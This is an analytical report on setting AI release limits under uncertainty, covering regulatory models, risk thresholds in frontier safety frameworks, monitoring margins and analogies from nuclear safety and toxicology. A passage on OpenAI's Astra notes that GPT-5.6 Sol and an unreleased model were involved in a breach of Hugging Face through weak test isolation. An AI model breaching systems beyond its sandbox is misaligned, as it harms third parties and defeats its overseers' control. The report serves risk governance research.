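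The release to a quarter of users in our table has the same limitation as the quota. It reduces the possible gain and the possible loss by the same factor, so the loss remains three times the gain. A safeguard can do better if it reduces the loss by a larger factor than the gain. For example, if it cut the gain from 40 to 20 and the loss from 120 to 30, the developer could release with a weight of up to 40% on the worst case instead of 25%.

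The model supports a fixed limit because it assumes that the organisation decides once and never learns from the results. Fudenberg and Liang leave the staged version to future work, noting that early use would reveal something about the AI's alignment but risk early harm. They also leave out partly aligned systems. The model requires the organisation to know how much its data could reveal, which is plausible for medical records but much less so for a general-purpose AI that anyone can ask about anything.

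### A limit that moves with the evidence

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a regulator who learns about a technology as a company develops or deploys it. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and each step the company takes is irreversible. The company accepts more risk than the regulator would, for example because others bear part of the harm. It knows at least as much as the regulator, who can't tell what else the company knows or exactly how much risk it would accept.

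Their best policy is a cap on the extent of the technology, with no tax or subsidy below it. The regulator raises or lowers the cap as its own evidence changes, always setting it where it would stop if it controlled the technology directly. They call this an adaptive sandbox, after the schemes in which financial regulators let firms try new products on a limited number of customers.

The argument that no policy can guarantee a better result has three steps:

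- The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't know. No policy can then do better than direct control, so no policy can guarantee more.
- If the company stops before it reaches the cap, it has learned something discouraging. The more cautious regulator would also have wanted to stop if it had known the same.
- If the company reaches the cap, the result is the same as under direct control.

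A subsidy below the cap would weaken the second step, because the company might continue after bad news in order to collect the money.

The cap protects against a danger that Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of being harmful, and a harmful system has a 20% chance of causing an accident at each stage of a release. With the gain of 40 and loss of 120 from our table, society should continue only if the probability that the system is harmful is below 25%. A company that bears half of the loss would continue at anything below 40%. After two stages without an accident, the probability falls to 39%, so the company continues, although society would need five such stages. The absence of accidents is evidence of safety, and the company's decision is sound given its share of the loss, but the evidence is not yet strong enough to justify the risk to everyone else.

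A tax set to correct the company's incentives at the start doesn't solve this, because the company's confidence can grow later. In one example, the regulator has a risk-aversion coefficient of 2. With a tax but no cap, the worst-case loss levels off as the technology advances if the company's coefficient is 1.6, but it grows without limit if the coefficient is 1.4.

If the regulator learns nothing, the cap never moves and works like a fixed threshold. If the regulator gets any useful evidence, a moving cap is better than a fixed threshold. Phased drug trials work in much the same way, since each phase allows more participants only if earlier results justify it.

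The policy is robust to what the company knows and wants, but not to ambiguity about the harm. The regulator in the model starts with a single probability that the technology is harmful and knows how to interpret its own evidence. A developer that is unsure of the distribution of harm can't make those judgements with confidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo argue for the form of the limit but don't calculate where it should be for AI. They acknowledge that regulators may learn little about AI unless they pay for research themselves.

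### Testing before a wider release

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume instead that a release can be reversed. In their model, a developer can release a system to some users in one period and withdraw it in the next, after which it does no further harm. The first period may reveal how harmful the system is, and this is more likely when there are more users. Developers expect the system to do less harm to others than the rest of society expects.

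The best policy depends on uncertainty, which here means the variance of an unknown quantity whose mean is zero. The harm from each use is the square of that quantity, so the expected harm equals this variance. The robust release rule instead uses the variance of the harm itself. If uncertainty is low, the regulator allows a full release at once. If it is high, the regulator limits the first period to a test of a set size and then approves or withdraws the system.

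We can work out the best size of a test with the original release table. Suppose the two distributions are equally likely, so a full release has an expected value of −40. A test on half of all users would certainly reveal the right distribution, and a test on a smaller share s would reveal it with probability √(2s). The test has an expected cost of 40s. Knowing the answer is worth 20 on average, because half of the time the developer can go on to a full release worth 40. If both periods count equally, the value of the test is

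20√(2s) − 40s.

This is highest at s = 1/8. The test then costs 5 and has a 50% chance of revealing the answer, for a net gain of 5. Without the test, the best choice would be to withhold the system and gain nothing.

The regulator has to set the size of the test as well as require one. If s is the share of users in the test, a developer who counts only half of the losses would see a cost of 10s instead of 40s and would test on half of all users. For society, a test of that size costs 20 and brings information worth 20, so the net gain is zero.

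Guerreiro and colleagues also ask whether taxes could replace the limit. A tax equal to the damage works if the developer and society agree on the risks. An optimistic developer expects to pay little, and one who thinks harm is impossible isn't deterred. The regulator could charge for expected damage in advance and adjust the tax for the developer's optimism, but would need to know what the developer believes. Developers would have a reason to feign pessimism, since the adjustment is smaller for pessimists. A limit on the number of users avoids this problem because it depends only on the regulator's beliefs.

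Those beliefs are a weakness of the model because the regulator averages over one distribution, which is assumed to represent society's view. A regulator with an ambiguity set would have to choose among several test sizes. The assumption that withdrawal works is reasonable for an AI system that users reach through the company's servers. It fails when the weights have been published or a user has already obtained dangerous instructions. In those cases Koh and Sanguanmoo's assumption of irreversible steps is more accurate, and each increase in access needs stronger evidence.

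### How unequal the costs of error must be

A regulator can wrongly stop a harmless system or wrongly allow a harmful one. Kaivanto analyses this choice with signal detection theory, a method for setting the cut-off of an imperfect test. Harmful systems tend to get higher scores on the test. The distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless systems, in standard deviations, is called d′. The regulator minimises the expected cost of errors by stopping a system if

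(likelihood of its score if harmful) / (likelihood of its score if harmless)

exceeds

(P(harmless) / P(harmful)) × (cost of wrongly stopping / cost of wrongly allowing).

In the release table, the two costs are 40 and 120. If harmful and harmless systems are equally common, the second expression is one third, so the regulator stops a system unless its score is more than three times as likely for a harmless system as for a harmful one. With normally distributed scores and a d′ of 1, the regulator stops 95% of harmful systems but also 73% of harmless ones. A better test, with a d′ of 3, stops 97% of harmful systems and only 13% of harmless ones.

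If wrongly allowing the system is so much worse than wrongly stopping it that the regulator would stop it after almost any score, the regulator has no reason to wait for the test. Kaivanto identifies this case with a weak form of the Precautionary Principle, which requires only cost-effective protection. At the opposite extreme, the regulator allows the system without waiting. This corresponds to a weak form of the Innovation Principle, which requires regulators to consider what society loses when they block a new technology. Between these extremes, the best policy is to wait and monitor. The stronger forms of the two principles conflict because each treats one kind of error as infinitely bad.

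How unequal the costs must be depends on the quality of the test. The table uses the same closeness to the extreme as Kaivanto's illustrations, where the regulator would stop about 99.6% of harmless systems. The expected cost of each error is its cost times the probability that a system is of the kind involved, harmful or harmless.

| d′ | Expected cost of wrongly allowing, relative to wrongly stopping, that justifies stopping without a test |
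|---|---|
| 0 | more than 1 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 23 |
| 2 | about 1,500 |
| 3 | about 260,000 |

A regulator with a good test should nearly always use it before deciding, but if the test is useless, the regulator should skip it and choose the option with the lower expected cost, however small the difference. Kaivanto adds that people who distrust the science in effect treat the test as useless (d′ = 0), so groups that disagree about the costs end up at opposite extremes.

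In our table, if half of all systems are harmful, the expected cost of wrongly allowing a system is 3 times that of wrongly stopping it, so a regulator with a d′ of 1 should wait and monitor. If only 1% are harmful, the expected cost of wrongly stopping it is 33 times that of wrongly allowing it, and the regulator should allow it immediately. If 90% are harmful, the expected cost of wrongly allowing it is 27 times that of wrongly stopping it, and the regulator should stop it immediately. A regulator who knows only that the share of harmful systems is between 1% and 90% can't use the formula to choose among these actions.

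Sandboxes fit the middle range because limits on time and users keep the loss from a mistake moderate while the regulator learns. Kaivanto considers them suitable for specific applications of AI but not for the underlying general-purpose models, which have too many possible uses for anyone to credibly list the losses from errors. The release table has the same difficulty, since someone has to supply the values 40, 120 and 150.

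### Harms that early stages don't reveal

A staged release is better than a fixed limit only if the early stages provide useful evidence. For frequent harms such as fraud, a few months with a limited number of users may provide enough. For rare catastrophes, a short period without one is weak evidence of safety, and limiting access makes it weaker. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or to have a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 billion loss. A year of full release without such a loss lowers the probability that the system is dangerous from 50% to 49.7%. If the risk is proportional to access, a year with an eighth of the users lowers it only to 49.97%.

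With so little to learn, the regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model would barely move the cap, and the information from the test in Guerreiro and colleagues' model would not justify running it. In Kaivanto's terms, d′ is close to zero. In all three analyses, the decision then rests on the existing evidence, much as it would with a fixed threshold.

Stages can still help if rare catastrophes have more frequent precursors, such as attempted attacks that fail or users who get past a safeguard. The regulator should decide before each stage which precursors would lower the cap and how few would justify raising it. Otherwise the company can present the absence of a disaster as proof of safety.

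## How developers and regulators treat uncertainty at a threshold

When a limited release reveals little about rare catastrophes, a developer has to decide using the evidence it already has. AI companies and regulators have informal methods for doing this. Several of these methods treat a doubtful case as dangerous, as a robust rule does, but they seldom specify how much doubt justifies this or how large a safety margin should be.

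### Dangers that a developer cannot rule out

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds. SiliconANGLE explains that a model can be rated "High" or "Critical" in cybersecurity, and that GPT-5.6 Sol and a few earlier models are rated High. A model is rated Critical if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

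Companies have sometimes treated a model as having crossed a risk threshold before they had proof. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user, as having High capability in biology, although the company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Two months earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its previous models because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic did rule out the next level of danger.

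OpenAI made a similar decision in August 2026 about Astra, a model still in development. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. The company was still testing the model, according to a news article on the website of US Rep. Lieu's office. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company expanded its safety tests, slowed development and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements.

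On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the company's evidence as preliminary. By 1 September, the company had run more tests and believed that Astra met the threshold, as it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI would limit the release because of concerns about hacking. Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model OpenAI has broadly deployed and describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

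"Cannot rule out" describes a worst-case test. Suppose c measures a model's ability, c* is the threshold, and the evidence leaves a set of plausible values for c. There are three cases:

- If every plausible value is below c*, the developer can rule the capability out.
- If some values are below c* and others are not, the developer can't rule it out.
- If every plausible value is at or above c*, the developer has established the capability.

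A developer who adds safeguards in the second case bases that decision on the highest plausible value. This case corresponds to the "unresolved" result in Ahadi and Paynabar's procedure, but the developer also has a policy for how to respond.

The phrase doesn't specify which values count as plausible. Suppose the threshold is a 15% success rate at breaking into well-protected systems, and a model fails in all 20 independent attempts. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on its success rate is 14%, so the developer can conclude that the model is below the threshold. At 99% confidence, the limit is 21%, and the developer can't. A company that doesn't publish its confidence level can reach either conclusion from the same test.

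For Astra, the margin was about three and a half weeks, the time between the start of the stricter controls and OpenAI's conclusion that the model met the threshold. If the company had waited for that conclusion, it would have spent those weeks developing a Critical model under weaker security. But one correct warning doesn't show how reliable the practice is. Judging that would require knowing how often a company had failed to rule out a capability that the model turned out not to have.

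False alarms are also less damaging here than under the release rule derived earlier. A developer following that rule withholds the system and loses all its benefits, while OpenAI responded by slowing down, testing more and adding protections. A developer can reasonably use a wider set of plausible values when the precaution is less burdensome.

Even a correct rating doesn't establish the probability of harm, because it covers only what the model can do. Fortune reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, which OpenAI has since deactivated, were involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sol was rated High, one level below Critical. The breach depended partly on how well OpenAI had isolated its tests, and OpenAI has since been working on better isolation.

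### Frameworks without a stated tolerance

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

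Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could measure. A developer can meet such a threshold by reinterpreting the word. Stelling and colleagues point out that an explicit tolerance would show when a company weakens its standards.

Most companies also scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks. In this report's terms, their ambiguity sets contain only dangers they have already listed. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Such a list is hard to complete for a general-purpose model because its abilities depend on the prompts and tools that users give it.

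Several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors' models, which can let total risk rise with each release. Suppose each release is allowed to add up to 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of a catastrophe from the models already available. Ten releases could then add one percentage point while each stayed within its limit.

The scores have limits as evidence. Stelling and colleagues all worked at SaferAI when they did the study, and some of them had helped write the risk management framework their criteria come from. They also assessed companies' written documents, so a company may be more or less careful than its document suggests. Still, the finding about tolerances is easy to check, because a reader can see whether a document states a probability.

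OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This comes close to a harm limit, but the framework's thresholds describe capabilities and don't specify how much risk of such harm is tolerable.

### The safety margin in the European code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets certain criteria.

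Under the Code, a company has to define measurable tiers for each large-scale risk, based mainly on what the model can do, and explain how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It also has to include an "appropriate" safety margin for each risk. The margin should allow for abilities that improve after testing, tests that miss some of what the model can do, and safeguards that people get around.

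The Code therefore lists sources of error that belong in the ambiguity set but doesn't fix the size of any of them. The company proposes the margin, and the AI Office can question it. Suppose a model succeeds in 4% of attacks in testing, and the tolerable rate is 15%. A company might assume that better prompts could multiply the success rate by 1.5 and later improvements by 2, for a worst case of 12%. A regulator who assumed a factor of 2 for each would get 16% and reject the model, and both could defend their margins as appropriate.

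Stelling and colleagues also think thresholds should include safety margins, because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. If a company had to publish the factors behind its margin, outsiders could at least compare them with how much earlier models improved after testing.

### Thresholds that inform a decision

Koessler and colleagues advised in 2024 that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. Under this approach, exceeding a threshold could, for example, oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, which might have the power to veto the release. It could also trigger more tests by outside evaluators.

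A company could release a system when even the worst-case probability of harm is within the tolerance, withhold it when the nominal estimate exceeds the tolerance, and call in outside evaluators when only the worst case exceeds it. In our example, the highest probability of $1 billion in harm is 0.254% and the nominal (lognormal) estimate is 0.028%. The tolerance of 0.1% lies between them, so the company would call in outside evaluators.

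A drawback of this advice is that a consideration that only informs a decision can be outweighed, and companies have strong commercial reasons to outweigh it. Koessler and colleagues list preventing motivated reasoning about acceptable risk among the benefits of thresholds. But they would let a company keep a capability threshold that its risk estimates suggest is too lax if the benefits are substantial or the company has good reasons to distrust the estimates. Requiring a fixed step, such as outside review, preserves some of the discipline that thresholds provide without treating the estimate as exact.

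They also noticed that companies at the time mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was. Such a threshold can be too strict, because other obstacles may stop the harm. It resembles a robust rule with a tolerance of zero, under which any possible route to catastrophe is enough to cross the threshold.

In 2024, three companies had published frameworks with capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues' later review covers twelve frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating it, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The fines may give companies a reason to keep their wording vague, since a precise tolerance is easier to break.

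Researchers have also built quantitative models of AI risk, but the tenfold differences described earlier show that estimates are still unreliable. This unreliability was the main reason for the advice. An estimate that varies by a factor of ten can show that a release needs more scrutiny, but it is too imprecise to settle a case as close as our example, which fails the robust threshold by a factor of two and a half.

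### An internal limit below the real one

*CENTRY*, the 2026 proposal for monitoring AI systems after release, has an explicit allowance for error. A monitor estimates the probability p̂ that a system's risk will exceed its budget. If the true probability may be higher than the estimate by up to ε, and the permitted probability is δ, the monitor has to keep

p̂ ≤ δ − ε.

This is a robust rule whose stated set contains every probability up to the estimate plus the maximum error, p̂ + ε. If the permitted probability is 0.1% and the error is at most 0.04%, the internal limit on the estimate is 0.06%. If the error could be 0.1% or more, no positive estimate would be low enough.

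The monitor can't observe the true risk, so it relies on a rating. The most dangerous mistake is a miss, where the rating is within its limit but the true risk exceeds the budget. If η is the probability of a miss and r is the probability that the rating exceeds its limit, then

P(risk exceeds its budget) ≤ η + r.

The result holds because the rating either misses or reflects each excess. To keep the total at or below δ, the system must therefore keep r at or below δ − η. A higher miss rate lowers the limit on high ratings, just as a larger calibration error lowers the limit on the estimate.

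The guarantee depends on how accurately the error is measured. *CENTRY* divides risk among data, hardware and the model, so a year of monthly checks involves 36 separate probabilities. Dividing a yearly tolerance of 0.1% equally leaves about 1 in 36,000 for each. A developer would need about 108,000 independent cases without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below that figure. The true risk in each case would have to be known by some other means, and no such collection of cases exists for catastrophes.

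A stricter limit also causes more false alarms. If a normally behaving system's rating follows a bell curve and the limit is d standard deviations above the average, the false-alarm rate is at most ½e^(−d²/2). Lowering the limit from three standard deviations to two raises this bound from 0.6% to 6.8%. The numbers in *CENTRY*'s example of an assistant for doctors are invented for illustration. The formulas convert a known error rate into a margin, but the error rate has to come from tests of the particular system.

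### Mean estimates in nuclear regulation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is less cautious when it compares risk with a threshold. Under its 1986 policy on safety goals, it compares the mean estimate of the risk with the goals, but also asks analysts to quantify and understand the important uncertainties. According to Koessler and colleagues, the goals help the NRC judge whether to impose new requirements on nuclear plants in general. A risk threshold could similarly help set capability thresholds for AI.

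Uncertainty affects a mean estimate. Suppose engineers put the yearly probability of damage to a reactor core at 1 in 100,000. They think the true figure is equally likely to be higher or lower, and they are 95% sure that it is at most ten times as high. If their uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, the mean is about 2.7 in 100,000. If they are 95% sure only that the true figure is at most 30 times as high, the mean rises to about 8.5 in 100,000, because the high values pull up the average.

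Both plants would meet the NRC's core damage benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year if the regulator used the mean estimates. A regulator who used the top of the 95% range would get 1 in 10,000 for the first plant and 3 in 10,000 for the second, and would reject the second. The choice between a mean and a worst case can therefore decide whether a nuclear plant passes too, even with measured failure rates for many of its parts.

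The NRC also relies on defence in depth, the use of several barriers so that no single failure releases dangerous amounts of radiation. The metal casing around the fuel, the reactor vessel and the containment building each hold back radioactive material. The NRC requires these barriers even if the calculated risk is low, which protects the public when the calculation is wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest that AI companies should also consider defence in depth when they set capability thresholds, along with separating powers between decision-makers and designing systems to fail safely.

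An extra safeguard helps less if it tends to fail when the others do. Suppose the developer in our example adds a safeguard that fails to stop 30% of catastrophes, whatever their cause. The highest probability of $1 billion in harm then falls from 0.254% to 0.076%, and the release passes. But if the developer knows only that the safeguard fails in 30% of tests, the highest probability is still 0.254%, because all the catastrophes may be among those failures. An attacker skilled enough to get past the other safeguards may get past this one too.

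### Fixed factors in toxicology

Toxicologists often set a safe dose for people by taking the highest dose that causes no observed harm in animals and dividing it by 100. If that dose is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the acceptable intake for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day. One factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, and another for some people being more sensitive than others. Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed this 100-fold margin in the 1950s. Regulators may add further factors when important studies are missing.

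The ambiguity set here contains every combination of the two differences up to a factor of ten each, and the rule uses the most extreme combination. Regulators choose the factors for chemicals in general, so a manufacturer can't pick a smaller margin for its own product just because it is confident.

Multiplying the factors assumes that both differences are at their largest together. Suppose each factor of ten covers 95% of substances, the differences are independent, and both follow lognormal distributions centred on no difference. Dividing by 100 then covers 99% of substances, and dividing by 26 would cover 95%. Someone who knew only the mean and variance of the logarithm of the combined difference would have to divide by about 5,600 to guarantee covering 95%. Toxicologists can use much smaller factors if they have evidence about the shape of the distribution, such as data on substances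 tested in both animals and people.

The release rule based on the mean alone also uses a fixed factor. At a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, the developer divides the harm limit by 1,000 to get the highest permitted mean. With toxicology's factor of 100, the example would just pass, because its mean of $10 million is a hundredth of the $1 billion limit. But a factor of 100 would guarantee only that the probability of reaching the limit is at most 1%, ten times the tolerance.

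Anthropic's first scaling policy, from 2023, used a different kind of fixed factor. The company wanted its tests to give warning while a model still had only one-sixth of the effective computing power at which it would become dangerous. Effective computing power also counts improvements in training methods. This margin is easy to check, but its reliability depends on how closely danger is linked to computing power. A margin set by dividing a test score by ten would be harder to interpret, because a model that solves 4% of a set of hacking tasks isn't necessarily a tenth as dangerous as one that solves 40%.

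### The numbers a mean-variance rule needs

A developer who wanted to apply the mean-variance margin would need several quantities that current AI frameworks mostly lack.

| Quantity | What AI frameworks typically contain |
|---|---|
| Harm limit | Words such as "severe", or a rough range |
| Tolerance | Words such as "acceptable" |
| Mean harm over a fixed period | Results of capability tests |
| Standard deviation of harm | No equivalent |
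| Possible error in the mean and standard deviation | General statements about uncertainty or a safety margin |

OpenAI's definition of severe harm refers to "hundreds of billions of dollars" without giving an exact limit or a tolerated probability. Suppose a regulator set the limit at $200 billion and tolerated a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of exceeding it. A release would pass if its mean yearly harm were at most $200 million. With a higher mean, it could still pass if the standard deviation were low enough, which for a mean of $500 million would be at most about $6.3 billion.

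A test of whether a model can find unknown security flaws gives neither figure. Converting its result into dollars of harm would require a risk model like those described earlier. The definition also includes deaths and injuries, which a regulator would have to express in dollars or limit separately. With two limits, each with a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, the probability of exceeding at least one could be as high as 2 in 1,000.

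A company could choose a harm limit and a tolerance today, even without a reliable estimate to compare with them. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set such limits, because most of the people who would bear the harm are outside the company.
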